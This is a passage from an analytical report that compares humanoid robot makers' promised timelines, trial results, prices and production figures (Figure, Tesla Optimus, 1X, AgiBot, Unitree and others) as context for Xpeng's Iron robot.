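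The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. An otherwise identical model that had not first been trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people at work, succeeded in 9%, according to ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Success varied by chore, with 67% for making the bed and 40% for tidying toys, according to Hart's *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (2026).

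The score for toys is low partly because the robot has to succeed with every toy. With 14 toys to put away, a robot that handles each one correctly 94% of the time will finish the room in about 40% of attempts. Figure's robot may therefore be fairly good with single objects and still leave a room that most families wouldn't consider tidy.

In what Figure calls a "zero-shot" result, the robot had practised all three chores elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to it. This is a much harder test than repeating a chore in a familiar room. Some of Figure's competitors deny that the model generalises, according to the headline of GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Testing the robot on a chore it had never practised would help to settle that argument.

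In a podcast published on 16 November, Adcock said he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home "in the next sub six months, perhaps even sooner", but added that he could not promise it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) puts this at roughly May 2027 and notes that nobody has independently tested Figure's home demonstrations.

The robot still failed often in the September trials. If Figure ran each chore the same number of times, the robot must have succeeded with the towels about 62% of the time. A robot attempting all three chores in a row would then finish them all in about one home out of six. Figure has since trained a newer model, which Adcock calls "baby AGI" (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*). Repeating the 420 trials with that model would show how much better it is.

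Figure's original plan, which allowed two years from early 2025, has turned out to be more accurate than its accelerated one. The original date of early 2027 is close to Adcock's new target, while the accelerated date of 2025 passed with little more than a trial in his own house. Families still wouldn't be able to order a robot straight away in May 2027, because Adcock says consumer sales will follow only once Figure has proved that its robots are safe and reliable.

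Figure's CEO expects families to lease its robot for about $600 a month, according to Wallstreetcn's *Figure CEO* (2026). Over five years that would come to about $36,000, compared with more than $45,000 to buy an Iron.

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance, and no court has tried the claims.

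Figure's slow production should also worry Xpeng. The company had built its 1,000th Figure 03 by early November 2026, about 13 months after unveiling the model, an average of fewer than 80 a month. Xpeng hopes to build more than 1,000 in a month. But each Figure 03 costs 90% less to make than its predecessor, and Adcock says the factory could make 40,000 a year at full speed.

### What Figure learned from factory work

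Figure's experience also suggests that workplace use can help improve a household robot. Its previous model worked 10-hour shifts lifting parts at a BMW factory, according to the company's account in TIME's *The Robot in Your Kitchen*. The robots contributed to more than 30,000 cars, and the work revealed weak points in the forearm and wrist electronics. Sacra's *Figure AI* reports that Figure redesigned these parts for Figure 03.

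This is the best evidence for Xpeng's plan to put Iron in showrooms before homes. A wrist that fails after weeks of lifting in a factory would also fail in a kitchen, but the factory has technicians who can find out why. Iron's months in showrooms could reveal similar faults in its legs, battery and skin, though probably few in its hands.

Figure's robot had to learn housework separately from factory work. In *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, Figure reports that it used the same AI design for folding towels as for handling parcels, but had to train the model on towels. The jump from 9% to 56% in unfamiliar homes came from videos of people. Figure's industrial work contributed a sturdier body and a training method, and Xpeng should probably expect no more from its shops.

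### Cleaning by the hour

Some start-ups charge households for cleaning by a robot instead of selling them one. Gatsby, in San Francisco, launched a service in May 2026 that cleans a flat with a humanoid for $150 a visit, using robots from other makers. Tau Robotics, also in California, charges $30 an hour for a robot that vacuums, wipes kitchen counters and takes out the rubbish (Broderick, 2026, *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots*). Neo's monthly fee would pay for about three visits from Gatsby or nearly 17 hours from Tau.

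A visiting robot can go back to a workshop after each job, and its operator can turn down homes that are too difficult. The robot also works for many families instead of standing idle in one home. Such a service could suit Xpeng, which is reserving nearly all its robots for commercial partners, because a cleaning company would count as one.

At the low end of the price range, a San Francisco start-up called Nori sells a household robot for $1,688. Ghoshal (2026), in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, reports that its second batch, due in autumn 2026, would be only 100 robots. Owners can customise the robot and teach it tasks, so it is more a project for enthusiasts than a finished helper.

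### Wheels instead of legs

Sunday, another Californian start-up, unveiled its robot Memo in November 2025. Memo has two arms and a wheeled base instead of legs. The company planned to place the first robots with 50 families in late 2026. That period has only just begun, so it is too early to measure any delay.

The main advantage of wheels is that the robot stays upright when its power fails. It tips over only when its centre of mass moves beyond the edge of its base. With a base 60 cm wide and a centre of mass 50 cm above the floor, someone would have to tilt it by about 31 degrees to tip it over. It could also brake to a stop from one metre per second within about nine centimetres without toppling, if the wheels gripped the floor. Wheels don't remove the danger completely, because if the robot lifted something heavy and its centre of mass rose to 90 cm, the tipping angle would shrink to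 18 degrees.

Wheels also simplify the AI's task, because the robot doesn't have to learn to keep its balance while it reaches for a cup. They save battery power too, since the robot doesn't have to power legs to stand still. This fits Rodney Brooks's expectation that successful humanoids will have wheels.

Wheels limit where a robot of this kind can go. It can't climb stairs, and one with a 60-centimetre base can't enter a 50-centimetre gap between a bed and a wall. Figure argues that wheeled robots need enough open floor to move and turn, while homes are narrow and cluttered. Its robot had to squeeze into tight spaces to make some of the beds.

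How much a household robot needs legs depends on the home. A wheeled robot would struggle in an American house with a bedroom upstairs and a washing machine in the basement. Most families in large Chinese cities live in flats on one floor, where it could reach nearly everything. Legs therefore bring the least benefit relative to the risk of a fall in Xpeng's domestic market, and the case for legs on a household Iron rests mostly on export markets and on people's liking for a human shape.

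### Learning in homes or in shops first

The best argument for starting in homes is that robots would get more varied experience, which mattered a lot in Physical Intelligence's household tests. If 10,000 Neos each worked an hour a day, 1X would collect 10,000 hours of experience daily from 10,000 different homes. One Iron in each of Xpeng's 731 stores could collect about 6,000 hours a day, but the showrooms sell the same cars and customers mostly ask the same questions.

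There is a financial argument for starting in workplaces. According to Sacra's *Capital Shapes Early Humanoid Market*, the robot maker Foundation chose industry first because repetitive jobs produce useful data and are worth money to the customer immediately. A shop, unlike a family, also has staff to deal with the robot's failures.

Figure is trying to get the variety without putting robots in customers' homes. In *Project Go-Big*, it reports teaching a robot to navigate using only videos of people. An agreement with the property company Brookfield gives it access to video from 100,000 homes, according to Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy*. By November 2026, Index was receiving 81 minutes of video every second, or about 117,000 hours a day, many times what either robot fleet in the comparison above could record. For delicate work, though, Figure will probably still need recordings that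 include touch.

Xpeng will probably need more than one of these approaches. It could start recording people doing chores in their own homes now, without waiting for commercial success. If it leaves that work until after deploying Iron in shops, one to two years looks short for getting the robot ready for homes. Figure had been working publicly towards homes for about 19 months when its robot scored 56% on three chores.

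| Maker and robot | First home date promised | State in early December 2026 | Price | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X, Neo | Tests in hundreds of homes by the end of 2025; customer deliveries in 2026 | In production; deliveries due by 31 December | $20,000, or $499 a month | Remote operator for chores it hasn't learned |
| Figure, Figure 03 | Home tests in 2025 | 56% success in 30 rented homes; not on sale to families | About $600 a month, planned | No remote operator in the home trials; people could step in for safety |
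| Sunday, Memo (wheeled) | 50 families in late 2026 | Trial due about now | Not announced at launch | Unclear until the trial produces results |

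## Rivals that start in factories, laboratories and shops

1X and Figure are aiming at families, but most humanoids go to organisations. Makers shipped more than 38,000 worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). The five largest suppliers are all Chinese, and none of them makes cars.

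Tesla is the carmaker most similar to Xpeng. Like Xpeng, it designs its own AI chips, plans to use its robot at its own sites first, and expects robots to become a bigger business than cars. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, thinks the Optimus robot could eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue.

### The dates Musk has given for Optimus

Tesla announced Optimus in August 2021 and showed a prototype a year later. The table lists Musk's main forecasts since then.

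| When Musk said it | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Orders within three to five years, at under $20,000 | No orders or price yet |
| July 2024 | Low production for Tesla's own use in 2025, high production for other companies in 2026 | No deliveries to other companies |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025 | About 500 at most |
| October 2025 | Third version (V3) shown in early 2026; a line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026 | V3 not formally unveiled; most of the line installed |
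| January 2026 | Sales to the public in 2027 | Open |
| October 2026 | First deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Open |
| 19 November 2026 | Household chores within 12 to 18 months | Open |
| 3 December 2026 | A useful robot made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027; homes in roughly a year | Open |

Tesla missed its targets most clearly in 2025. Electrek reports that Musk predicted roughly 10,000 robots for that year, then admitted in January 2026 that none was doing useful work in Tesla's factories. Longport (2025) gives a lower target of 5,000 for 2025, followed by 50,000 in 2026, and says Musk dropped the 2025 target mainly because of problems with the robots' hands. According to the research firm Omdia, Tesla was one of several makers that each shipped between 150 and 500 robots in 2025 (*Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*, Eurasia Magazine,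 2026). Tesla had no outside customers, so the robots it shipped must have been for its own use.

Musk's forecast for the production line has been more accurate. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reported a plan for a line that could make a million robots a year by the end of 2026, and Tesla had installed most of it by October 2026. The V3 robot itself is late. Tesla planned to unveil it in the first quarter of 2026, then in July or August, and Musk still gave no date at the shareholder meeting on 3 December, according to CFi's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月* (2026).

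The start of Tesla's sales to other companies has slipped too. In July 2024 Musk hoped to supply them in 2026, but in October 2026 he expected to start around the end of 2027, a delay of at least a year in 27 months. If the date kept slipping at that rate, Tesla would make its first outside delivery around November 2028, though this is only a rough forecast.

### What Tesla has built

Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in early May 2026 and converted their production line in Fremont, California, to build Optimus robots. According to a report by the technology news site The Information, summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla's output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, and managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

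If "several hundred" means 300, Tesla was building about 1,300 robots a month in August, more than the 1,000 a month that Xpeng had hoped to reach by December. Tesla hasn't confirmed the figure. Its third-quarter report describes production as an "Early Ramp" and leaves Optimus capacity blank, according to Yi's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026).

Tesla keeps most of these robots in-house for testing, training and data collection. The few in its factories work in supervised areas, on tasks that engineers have programmed. The Information also reported fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers that couldn't maintain quality at volume. Tesla plans to sell a different version from V3, the one now in production, because the commercial robot has to pass stricter durability tests.

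*Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Musk said on Tesla's October earnings call that the line would take "a year, maybe longer" to reach its full rate. That rate is about 20,000 robots a week. Each robot has around 10,000 parts, according to Yi, and production can go no faster than the slowest supplier allows.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk listed the AI, the mechanical design and reliability as remaining problems. Reliability includes making sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month. Fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant use, and they can't heal as skin does.

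Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks, in what it calls the Optimus Academy. Like Xpeng, it has no fleet of robots collecting data the way its cars do. Xpeng hopes to sell about that many robots in 2027. It can reasonably sell earlier because guiding visitors takes far less practice than factory work. But Tesla's plan suggests that Xpeng may need many more robots practising household work than it has so far described.

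Xpeng is ahead on the processor because Iron already has its Turing chips, while Tesla is still waiting for its next chip, AI5. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) puts AI5 production in the second quarter of 2027, so Tesla will have to change the robot's computer in the same year that it wants to expand production most.

### When Optimus might reach homes

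Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, points out that reports of Tesla's December shareholder meeting disagree about when Optimus could reach homes. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports Musk saying that it could reach consumer homes in roughly a year. National Business Daily's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026) reports only that deliveries to customers outside Tesla should begin around the end of 2027. According to CFi, Musk gives the one-year estimate to friends who ask when they can buy an Optimus.

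Musk's other statements make a household launch in 2027 unlikely. He told investors in October that the first outside customers would use Optimus for industrial jobs, and Yi concludes that nobody should expect large-scale sales in 2027. In November Musk again put heavy industry before homes. He also said that Optimus would be able to take out the rubbish, wash dishes and put them in the cupboard within 12 to 18 months, according to ITHome's *马斯克：预计未来12-18个月Optimus人形机器人能做家务劳动* (2026). That means between November 2027 and May 2028, and the robot would still have to become reliable enough to sell to families.

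If Tesla delivers its first robots to factories at the end of 2027, they would reach homes in 2028 at the earliest. As with Brian Gu's forecast, some reports repeated the date without the condition that robots work for companies first.

In November, Musk promised to show Optimus in ordinary, unscripted interaction within one or two months, which may be a better test. Tesla's earlier demonstrations drew criticism for being staged, so it will matter whether anyone controls the robot remotely and whether the audience can choose the task.

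### Hyundai and BYD

Hyundai, the South Korean carmaker that controls Boston Dynamics, has a slower plan. The two companies presented the production version of their Atlas humanoid at the CES trade show in January 2026. It is 1.9 metres tall and weighs about 90 kg, nearly 50% more than Iron. They promised the first robots to Hyundai's own robot training centre and to the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and planned a factory that could build 30,000 robots a year by 2028.

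Atlas is due to start sorting parts at Hyundai's car plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028, and assembling components by 2030. The plan includes no date for home use. Hyundai is allowing about two years for Atlas to move from one factory job to a harder one, in a building whose layout the company controls. Moving from showrooms to private homes is a bigger step, so Gu's timeline of one to two years looks short.

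Lambert judged in October that Xpeng and Boston Dynamics were at least as far along as Tesla, despite Musk's claim that nobody was close. That is a fair assessment of the robots' abilities, since Tesla's engineers say its robot's hands and AI are unfinished. But Tesla has built far more robots than Xpeng.

BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, has shown much less. Kitson lists it among the Chinese companies developing their own humanoids but gives no model or date. BYD has also invested in AgiBot and let UBTech train humanoids in a BYD factory, so it can learn from specialists while it decides how much to build itself.

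### Whether car factories have made anyone faster

AgiBot, a Shanghai company that started in 2023 and has never built a car, had made 20,000 robots by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It had announced its 5,000th in December 2025, so it averaged nearly 1,700 a month over about nine months. Xpeng would need to sell robots at about the same rate to reach 20,000 in 2027.

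The comparison slightly favors AgiBot because some of its robots are small or have wheels instead of legs, which makes them easier to build than an adult-sized walking robot with 21 degrees of freedom in each hand. Still, AgiBot shows that a company can reach this volume without a car business.

A car factory provides floor space, power, trained workers and people who know how to run a production line. Tesla was building several hundred robots a week within about three months of closing its Model S and Model X lines, which few start-ups could have done. It moved workers and engineers from those lines, and dozens more from the Model Y, to the robot.

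In an earnings-call transcript from AllMind AI, Musk says he expects the Optimus robot to be the hardest product Tesla has ever had to scale up, because every part is new. Tesla could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens for its first cars from existing suppliers, but "with Optimus, there is no supply chain".

A million Optimus robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, the precision gears in their joints, or about six times current world output, according to QbitAI's *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台* (2026). That implies world output of roughly 2.3 million a year, enough for about 167,000 such robots if nobody else bought any. When a shareholder asked about this, Musk said that Tesla is inventing new ways to make gears. He described some of these methods as more than ten times as efficient as existing ones, according to Cailian Press's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026).

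Xpeng faces the same shortage on a smaller scale. If Iron also needed 14 of these reducers, 20,000 robots would use 280,000, or about 12% of world output. That is a large but possible order for a new customer.

Car factories could matter more as production grows. A company can do much of the work by hand if it builds a few thousand robots, but to build hundreds of thousands it needs the automation and quality control that carmakers already know. Neither Tesla nor Xpeng has reached that scale, and for now the makers that started early with simpler robots are ahead.

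### Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech

These three companies shipped about three quarters of the world's humanoids in the third quarter of 2026. The 2025 figures in the table come from Omdia, as reported in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). The 2026 figures for AgiBot and Unitree come from Counterpoint, as reported in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026).

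| Maker | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped in the first half of 2026 | Main buyers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | About 9,700 | Hotels, entertainment, factories, logistics | About 200,000 yuan on average, at most |
| Unitree | 4,200 | More than 7,000 | Research, education, consumers | G1 from 99,000 yuan at its 2024 launch |
| UBTech | 1,000 | Roughly 650 to 1,000 | Carmakers and other industry | Not public |

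UBTech's range for 2026 is an estimate. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* ranks UBTech fourth for the half-year, behind Galbot and ahead of Leju Robotics, which shipped 650 robots. The top five companies had 86% of the market, and subtracting the other three companies' shipments leaves about 2,000 robots for Galbot and UBTech. UBTech shipped at most half of those, because it ranked below Galbot.

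AgiBot's average price comes from dividing its half-year revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan by the 9,700 robots it shipped. The true average is lower if some of the revenue came from software, services or other products. Even the calculated figure is about a third below the 300,000 yuan that He Xiaopeng has named as Iron's minimum price.

Unitree sells the cheapest robots of the three. Its G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs around 35 kg, and the basic version has no dexterous hands. In 2025 the company launched a cheaper model, the R1, at 39,900 yuan. The price of one Iron would have bought three G1s or seven R1s at their launch prices. By August 2026 Unitree had built about 18,000 humanoids, not counting wheeled models (Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026)).

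Unitree also made a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.82 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though it sells many robot dogs as well as humanoids. This supports He Xiaopeng's view that robots can be profitable long before they do housework. But staying ahead is expensive. Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) reports that Unitree's research spending rose 250% in the third quarter and its profit fell by more than 17%.

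UBTech concentrates on factory robots, which it sells to carmakers and other customers. In May 2025 its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told Bloomberg that it would also launch a $20,000 household companion that year. Industry has remained its main market, another sign that companies find it easier to announce a household robot than to build a business on one.

### What the robots do after delivery

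More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were for either entertainment and performances or research and data collection, according to Counterpoint Research. Service and guidance, the work Xpeng has chosen for Iron, came third with roughly 19%.

Of about 22,000 robots, more than 13,000 went to stages, laboratories and data centres for robot training. About 4,200 went to service and guidance, which leaves at most 4,600 for everything else, including factories and warehouses. So at most about 8,800 robots, or 40%, went to jobs that a shop, hotel or factory would otherwise pay a person to do, and some of those were probably trials.

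TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports another research firm's split, which is very different from Counterpoint's and puts more than 70% of robots in industrial and commercial uses. The two splits may be closer than they look, because a shopping centre that buys a dancing robot is a commercial customer, and so is a company that buys robots to record training data. Counterpoint's categories are more useful here because they describe the work rather than the buyer.

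Rental makes the picture even less clear. A rental firm may send one robot to a wedding on Saturday and a shop opening on Sunday. The firm earns money from both, and customers may be happy with the robot, but it is repeating a routine with a technician nearby.

### Why shipments don't measure progress towards homes

Shipment counts don't measure how well humanoids work on their own. If a data centre bought 100 humanoids and hired 100 people to move their arms by remote control, world shipments would rise by 100. A company that had ten robots do the laundry in ordinary homes for a month without human help would add only ten to the count, but it would be much closer to a household product.

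Many of the robots in the count also lack the hardware for housework. A basic G1, for example, has no fingers to hold a towel. Unitree does sell to consumers, so some humanoids are already in private homes, but owners who teach them to dance or box are using them as a hobby.

The count also doesn't measure use after delivery, so a robot that breaks in its second week and sits unused for the rest of the year is still included. Tesla, by contrast, has built far more robots than it has shipped to customers.

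High shipments help household robots indirectly by paying for better factories, lowering the price of joints and hands, and revealing which parts wear out. AgiBot told Global Times that building a prototype, designing it for mass production and maintaining it for years are entirely separate challenges. Judging by its numbers, it seems to have made progress on designing for mass production. The robots in data centres may eventually help train others to fold clothes. But none of these counts includes the hours a robot works without help outside its maker's premises, which a buyer would need to know to judge how near it is to working in homes.

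### How large Xpeng's target is

Two independent estimates of worldwide humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 are fairly close. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, counted about 19,100, and Counterpoint counted more than 22,000. The gap probably reflects different definitions and the companies' own reporting. Smart Analytics expects about 60,000 for the whole of 2026 and half a million by 2030, according to GDN Online (2026).

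Kitson also reports a forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley that China will export 50,000 humanoids in 2026, but this looks much more like an estimate of everything Chinese makers will ship, at home and abroad. They shipped over 97% of the world's humanoids in the first half of the year. If all 50,000 went abroad, they would make up more than 80% of a world total of 60,000, which is hard to believe when many of the best-known customers are Chinese.

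If Xpeng sold 20,000 robots in 2027, that would equal a third of the expected world market for 2026 and almost four times what AgiBot, the market leader, shipped in 2025. But the market is growing quickly. If sales rose at a steady rate from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, they would reach about 100,000 in 2027, and Xpeng would need a fifth of them.

Xpeng's chosen segment, service and guidance, is much smaller. It accounted for about 4,200 robots in the first half of 2026, or about 8,400 a year at that pace. Selling 20,000 guide robots would require more than twice the segment's current annual demand, and Iron costs more than most of its rivals. Xpeng could reach that number only if the segment grew very fast or if Iron could soon do other paid work.

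The 2030 target is further from outside forecasts. Xpeng's path to a million robots in total includes building 675,000 in 2030 alone, more than Smart Analytics expects all makers together to build.

### How the makers compare

| Maker | Promised start of volume production | Actual output | First workplace | Stated date for homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xpeng, Iron | January 2027 | First robot off the line in September 2026 | Xpeng's own stores | Planning one to two years after commercial success (Gu); broad use around 2029 or later (He Xiaopeng) |
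| Tesla, Optimus | By the end of 2026; now at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Several hundred a week in August 2026, for Tesla's own use | Tesla's own factories | Roughly a year from December 2026 |
| Hyundai and Boston Dynamics, Atlas | Factory for 30,000 a year by 2028 | Unclear | Hyundai's car plant in Georgia, from 2028 | None in the January 2026 plan |
| BYD | No clear date | Unclear | Unclear | No clear date |
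| AgiBot | Already under way | 20,000 built by September 2026 | Hotels, entertainment venues, factories | No firm date |
| Unitree | Already under way | About 18,000 two-legged robots built by August 2026 | Laboratories and universities | No firm date for housework |
| UBTech | Already under way | About 1,000 shipped in 2025 | Car factories | Household companion promised for 2025 |
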